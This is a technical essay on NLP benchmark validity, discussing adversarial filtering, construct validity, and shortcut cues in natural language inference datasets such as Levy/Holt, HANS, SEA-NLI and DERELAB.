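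This argument is stronger for training data than for tests. A model needs defaults, but a test of whether "owns" entails "bought" shouldn't reward a model for having memorized who bought YouTube. Less fine-tuning would also solve only part of the problem. It keeps a model from learning patterns specific to a dataset, but large language models already learn to use attestation and word frequency as cues in pretraining.

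### Items chosen because a model fails

Many dataset builders have filtered their data instead of balancing it, by running a model on the candidate items and keeping those it gets wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. On SWAG, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, early models scored 59%, and BERT soon reached 86%. Its successor, HellaSWAG, used stronger models as the filter, and scores on it rose from 47% to 93%.

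In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman, who had led the collection of SNLI, and Dahl argue against relying on tests like these. They agree that standard benchmarks are broken, because unreliable systems score so highly that better ones have little room to show improvement. Adversarial items guarantee lower scores, but in their view this "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". They call instead for larger, better-designed datasets, more reliable labels, and more attention to social bias.

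A model can fail an item because the item itself is bad, which is one reason to share their worry. If 2% of the candidates have wrong labels and a good model disagrees with most of those labels, the filter will keep nearly all the mislabeled items and discard most of the sound ones. The share of wrong labels in the finished test could then be many times higher than 2%. Levy/Holt's frequency-adversarial items may have a similar problem.

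A low score on filtered items also depends on which model did the filtering, so it's difficult to interpret as a level of ability. HANS avoids this problem because it uses items written around three stated rules, not items selected for a model's mistakes. A HANS score is good evidence about whether a model uses word overlap. But the items aren't a fair sample of the inferences people make, so the score doesn't measure a model's overall skill at NLI.

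### Construct validity

The underlying question in these disputes is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark can have correct labels and repeatable scores and still lack construct validity.

Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *RECIPE-MATCHING, NOT EQUIVALENCE*, show how to check whether a benchmark score reflects a shortcut. They studied a benchmark that asks a system to find a restatement of a given math problem among 117,088 documents. A language model had written every correct restatement from one fixed prompt. The team trained two copies of the same small model on 6,145 examples each. For one copy, a different company's model generated the examples from the benchmark's published prompt. For the other, an algebra program had verified every example.

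They then tested both copies on restatements that no language model had written, namely olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages.

| Test | Before training | Trained with the benchmark's prompt | Trained on verified examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, easy level | 8.3% | 62.4% | 17.1% |
| Real problems printed in two languages | 84.7% | 66.3% | 56.5% |

The 45-point lead on the benchmark shrank to about 10 points on the real duplicates, where both copies did worse than the untrained model. Training only on English may have made them worse at other languages. But on a smaller set of real duplicates within one language, the copy trained with the benchmark's prompt had no measurable lead. Much of what it had learned was how the benchmark's restatements are written.

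Li's team made a similar comparison for Levy/Holt, using BoOQA. The RoBERTa model trained on Levy/Holt's directional subset did far worse on BoOQA than on that subset, though BoOQA has cues of its own.

Whether a score is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support. The directional subset can show that a system has some information about which predicate is more general, but without unrelated pairs it can't show that the system recognizes entailment.

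The mix of items matters for the same reason. Xu and Gao's tie between GPT-4.1 and the one-turn classifier depended on about two thirds of the benchmark's errors being artificial. The classifier found 66% of the artificial errors, and GPT-4.1 found 48%. Of the natural errors, which the agents had made on their own, the classifier found 20% and GPT-4.1 found 55%. With more natural errors, GPT-4.1 would have scored clearly higher than the classifier. The mix of items in the full Levy/Holt dataset similarly inflates the scores of symmetric measures such as DIRT.

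### How SEA-NLI checks for cues

Newer datasets often report their own checks for artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (June 2026) tests knowledge of Southeast Asian culture. In one example, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The label is "contradiction" because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The test is supposed to measure this kind of memorized knowledge about a name, which would contaminate results on Levy/Holt.

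GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences under rules aimed at known artifacts. It couldn't form contradictions by just adding "not", use "might" in neutral hypotheses, or let a premise's three hypotheses differ in length by more than four words. In up to four rounds of filtering, GPT-5.2 then rewrote the pairs that either of two classifiers labeled correctly. Native speakers reviewed the final pairs and changed 8.9% of the labels, which shows why filtered items need a human check.

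The dataset's low hypothesis-only scores (21% to 29%) came from two language models. These scores are meaningful only if the models had trained on the dataset's labels, and they almost certainly hadn't. The paper describes models of this type as answering from a prompt without training, and their scores when given both sentences are identical to those in its main table of untrained results.

A model that hasn't been trained on SNLI can't reveal a cue that has to be learned from its labels. The word "cat", for example, doesn't suggest a contradiction until a model has seen thousands of them. Without a premise, an untrained model should answer "neutral" almost every time, which would explain the low scores.

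Two simpler checks in the same appendix are more informative. They use no language model, only a ranking by word overlap or length:

| Rule | Normal set (F1) | Hard set (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most overlap with the premise means entailment, least means neutral | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| Longest hypothesis means entailment, shortest means neutral | 39.0% | 54.0% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. The length rule, which uses only the hypotheses, scores 54% on the hard set, around twice what the language models scored without the premise. The team attributes this to the hard set having more entailments than other labels, which may well explain much of it. But counting shared words also scores 54% on the normal set, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the dataset is robust to simple artifacts.

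One of the two filters was a word-counting classifier trained on the dataset's labels, which gives better protection than the hypothesis-only check. But deleting the items whose labels a cue predicts correctly can reverse the cue's correlation with the label, as happened when He's team filtered SNLI. The direct test would be to train a new hypothesis-only classifier on part of the finished dataset and score it on the rest. With only 2,160 pairs, a low score would be weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, but a high score would show that the labels can still be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

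### Invented names

Another way to protect a test is to use names that no model can have read about. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), a benchmark released in August 2026, does this and tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new facts undermine it. A program generates made-up words such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw", states some general rules about them, and adds further facts one at a time. After each fact, the model judges whether the conclusion still holds. The program derives the correct answers from the rules, so no annotator's habits affect the labels.

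Invented names remove the usual kind of attestation. A model may have learned that penguins can't fly, but it has no stored facts about a Kitylu. Sadhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that correct answers can come only from reasoning over the stated premises.

The entities have invented names but real properties. For example, a Kitylu might be a tool made of titanium, and one rule might be that tools are generally made of titanium. What a model has already learned about tools and titanium could therefore help or hurt its performance. One invented tool name, "Atool", also gives away its category. The sentences come from fixed templates, in which "not" or "is an exception to the rule" often marks a fact that weakens the conclusion. A model could respond to those phrases without working through the rules.

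Sadhu and colleagues test for this by including negative-sounding facts that make no difference because the conclusion has already failed. In one part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly labeled 83.9% of these facts as weakening the conclusion. They don't compare invented names with real ones, so their results can't show how much memory would have helped. *MemoReason* makes that comparison for whole documents.

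*DERELAB* also shows that a wrong answer under one set of conditions can be misleading evidence that a model lacks an ability. When a new fact should have changed GPT-5-mini's answer from yes to no, the model 95.4% of the time recognized that the fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right final answer only 20.3% of the time. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its current answer than on facts that undermined it, but the gap was only 1 point with its extended reasoning mode turned on.

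Invented names would help less in Levy/Holt than they do here. They would block memorized facts, as type labels did in 2023, but the cues in the predicates would remain, because "widely used in" would still be longer and rarer than "used in". They would also remove information the task needs. "Kitylu eliminates Deraw" doesn't show whether Deraw is a headache or a patient, so the item would have to state that Kitylu is a drug and Deraw a symptom.
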